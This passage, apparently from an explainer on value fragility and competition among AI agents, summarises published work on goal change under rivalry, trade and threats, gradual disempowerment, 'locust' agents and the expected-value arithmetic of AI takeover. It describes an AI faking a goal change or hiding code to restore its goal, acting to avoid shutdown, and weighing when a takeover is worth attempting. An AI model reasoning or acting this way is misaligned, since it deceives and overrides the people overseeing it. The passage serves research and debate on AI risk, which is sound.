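|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90% |
| One billionth | 0.0000001% | 55% |
| A single unit | Almost nothing | 0% |

On the same numbers, dividing the universe could help even an onlooker who keeps nothing. Suppose each powerful agent has a 1% chance of having the same ideal world as the onlooker, and that any other agent's ideal world would be worthless to the onlooker. If one agent rules, the onlooker has a 1% chance of a perfect future. If 100 such agents divide the universe equally and their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one region is ideal for the onlooker. An onlooker with logarithmic values can expect at least 57% of the attainable value from this division, while one with linear values expects 1% whether or not the universe is divided.

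### Rivals can change an agent's goal

In 2020, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström described an exception to Yudkowsky's argument that an optimiser would have no reason to change a flawed goal. An agent may achieve its present goal better by adopting a different one, because other agents will then treat it better. This works only if the agent cares how other agents treat it and they can see at least part of its goal.

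In their example, a paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them later, but they would have no reason to believe it, since it would gain nothing by keeping the promise once it was powerful. It therefore rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, expecting this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would. When it later becomes unstoppable, it no longer wants to turn the programmers into paperclips.

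Rivalry could thus lead an agent to add some human value to a goal that lacked it, and that value might survive after the rivalry ended. But the agent would serve its old goal even better if it could fake the change, or hide a program that later restored the old goal. Its rivals also might not want anything good for people.

A series of voluntary changes can even reverse a goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally and each adopt a goal that gives equal weight to both objects. They then meet a third AI, which wants to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 30 units of each object, while surrender would produce 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, war scores 30 and surrender scores 50, so they surrender, and the former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe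 of paperclips. It could have prevented this if, when it first changed its goal, it had added a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal.

Miller and his co-authors thought that extreme competition might lead agents to give up nearly everything they originally valued. They imagined a wizard who destroys a starving city's food and then offers to free 70% of the inhabitants from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves most. If people cannot agree on a limit, nearly everyone either starves or injures themselves almost to the point of death. Similarly, if AIs at the edge of survival can get more resources by caring more about influencing their rivals, any that hold back will die out. Agreeing on a limit would let the AIs keep more of their original goals, but each would have an incentive to cheat.

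### Trade between value systems

Agents can also keep their goals and bargain over resources. Forethought thinks this is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if such futures are hard to reach. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved.

The gains from trade could be much larger on a cosmic scale. Most people might be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians might want as many galaxies as possible. If the first group kept the Milky Way and the second took the rest, each would get almost the best future it could imagine. Groups could also trade because they preferred different places, differed in how much they cared about the distant future, or had different attitudes to risk.

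The same resources can sometimes serve two values. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each controls half the universe. If each group uses its half only for its own value, it gets 50% of what it could have had. If they can instead fill both halves with beings who are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each group gets 90%.

Such compromises are less likely when both groups have linear values and very specific ideas about the best use of resources. Forethought adds that similar values can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with someone who mainly wants to protect nature. Optimisers with slightly different human-derived objectives might have the same problem as the worshippers, because they would want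 the same resources for incompatible versions of the same thing.

Trade also works only if somebody with power holds the values in question. Forethought's hopeful case assumes that at least one in a million people, weighted by power, would come to the right moral view and want to act on it. If only a few people or systems hold power, perhaps none of them would hold that view. A majority could also ban something that a minority valued highly.

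Threats could undo the gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. Suppose agents use 99% of the universe's resources for good things and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit used for harm counts 100 times as much as a unit used for good. The total is then 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than an empty universe.

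If agents carry out threats on even a small but meaningful scale, Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is likely only on a fairly narrow set of moral views. These views put a limit on value, subtract the bad from the good before applying that limit, and do not give the bad much more weight than the good. If people could prevent threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views Forethought considers, but still not on linear ones. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth.

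### When competition wears value away

Rivals may also destroy value that all of them would have liked to keep. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The automated companies start to trade mainly with one another, in a "production web" that works too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies do harm. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

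In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being left behind. The ending is the same, because the pressure to produce faster does not depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. Repairing the AI at one company would therefore not be enough to prevent the loss.

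Critics asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would stop doing so. It could invest as efficiently as its rivals and still give people the proceeds, and keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of an enormous economy. Critch replied that the companies would fail to agree to slow down together, even though every board would prefer that. Each board would instead tell its automated chief executive to consult it less often, because consultation slowed the company down. Small departures from what the owners wanted could then build up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions kept 99.99% of the remaining match with the owners' wishes, 37% would be left at the end.

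The critics are right that competition alone does not explain the disaster in Critch's story. The disaster also depends on the companies failing to agree on a slower pace, and AIs that can make binding agreements might be better than people at agreeing to slow down.

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger, "gradual disempowerment". People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because economies and governments need their work and participation. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence could weaken without any AI seizing power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* warns that AIs without conscious experience might then replace people, or that fierce competition between digital agents might remove most of the future's value.

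Carlsmith returned to competition in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, where he separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, such as an arms race or a rush to settle other galaxies. Everyone in it would prefer to slow down, so an enforceable agreement would help them all. The second arises when having good values is a competitive disadvantage.

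Agents with good values would often not be at a disadvantage when competing with agents that lack them. A utilitarian, for example, can gather resources in the same way as a paperclip maximiser and use them differently at the end. Christiano called the assumption that this is always possible "strategy-stealing". The assumption could fail if good agents refuse to lie or exploit others, or if they have to protect fragile human bodies.

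It could also fail against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that value only growth and the consumption of resources. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser would rather keep the galaxy for paperclips, so it would sign a treaty against such waste, but a locust would not. If burning resources let locusts grow by an extra 1% in each of 1,000 rounds of expansion, they would end up with about 21,000 times as much as an equally matched rival. The advantage may not compound, because nothing can travel faster than light and settled galaxies may be easy to defend. A reader who discussed the talk with Carlsmith thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, and guessed that locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%.

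Preventing locusts altogether might require somebody to control which agents anyone can create and how fast those agents can grow. That much control would bring back the danger of a single unchecked optimiser. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need some limits of this kind.

He is less certain that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts that faced serious competition would probably need to be intelligent, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. But it would contain war, and perhaps a great deal of suffering.

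Beren (2026) is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, because competition produced human values. A group that cooperates can usually defeat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured friendship and kindness, along with anger at cheats. Competition also need not make everything alike. Many kinds of plankton coexist in fairly uniform water, even though they compete fiercely. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

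Beren thinks cooperative values evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, and can gain from working together. The agents must also have limited computing power. A person follows a rule such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them out might cooperate whenever that benefited it, without having cooperative values. AIs might also merge instead of cooperating, which would change these conditions entirely.

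A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong forum version of the talk, objected that real friendship means caring about a friend for their own sake. A sufficiently capable AI could behave like a friend for strategic reasons alone. A busy and peaceful world of such AIs might contain very little that matters to someone who values friendship itself. Humans would also not meet the condition of roughly equal power among much stronger AIs, so even AIs that were kind to one another might have no reason to be kind to people.

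### Easy and hard takeovers

Value fragility also affects whether agents will share power at all. But it matters little when an AI can take over easily and in many different ways, because even a small gain is then enough reason to do so.

When a takeover is hard, the AI has to compare the risk of attempting one with its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith pointed out that the fragility of value applies to the AI as well as to people, so each may see little value in a world optimised for the other's goals. Each side would then think that losing control meant losing almost everything.

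Suppose the AI values complete control at 1 and a failed takeover at 0, and has no objection to the methods it would have to use. If it values a human-run world at 0.01, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1%.

People could make a human-run world more attractive to the AI by sharing power. If they guaranteed it 1% of the 10<sup>20</sup> units of resources, an AI with logarithmic values would already have 90% of the value it could get from owning everything, so it would fight only if its chance of success were above 90%. An AI with linear values would fight at any chance above 1%. Guaranteeing the linear AI 30% of the resources would raise the chance it needed to 30%.

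An AI that needs allies also has less to gain from a takeover. If 20 AIs with different linear goals took over together and divided everything equally, each would get 5%. If people had already guaranteed each of them 4%, the takeover would need more than an 80% chance of success to be worthwhile.

Carlsmith gave other reasons why an AI might accept a human-run world. Humans might share power among themselves, or never optimise the future very hard. The AI might care only about the next few years, before human values could reshape much of the universe. It might also have been trained to care about following instructions or finishing its task, which a takeover could prevent. He found it somewhat strange to imagine AIs reasoning about value fragility at all, but thought sufficiently intelligent ones would probably notice if the claim was true.

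A guarantee affects the AI's decision only if it believes people will keep their word. People also need a reason to believe the AI. If it accepts a bargain because a takeover would probably fail, the bargain gives it no reason to stay peaceful once a takeover is certain to succeed, unless by then it values the bargain itself or other agents are still strong enough to enforce it.
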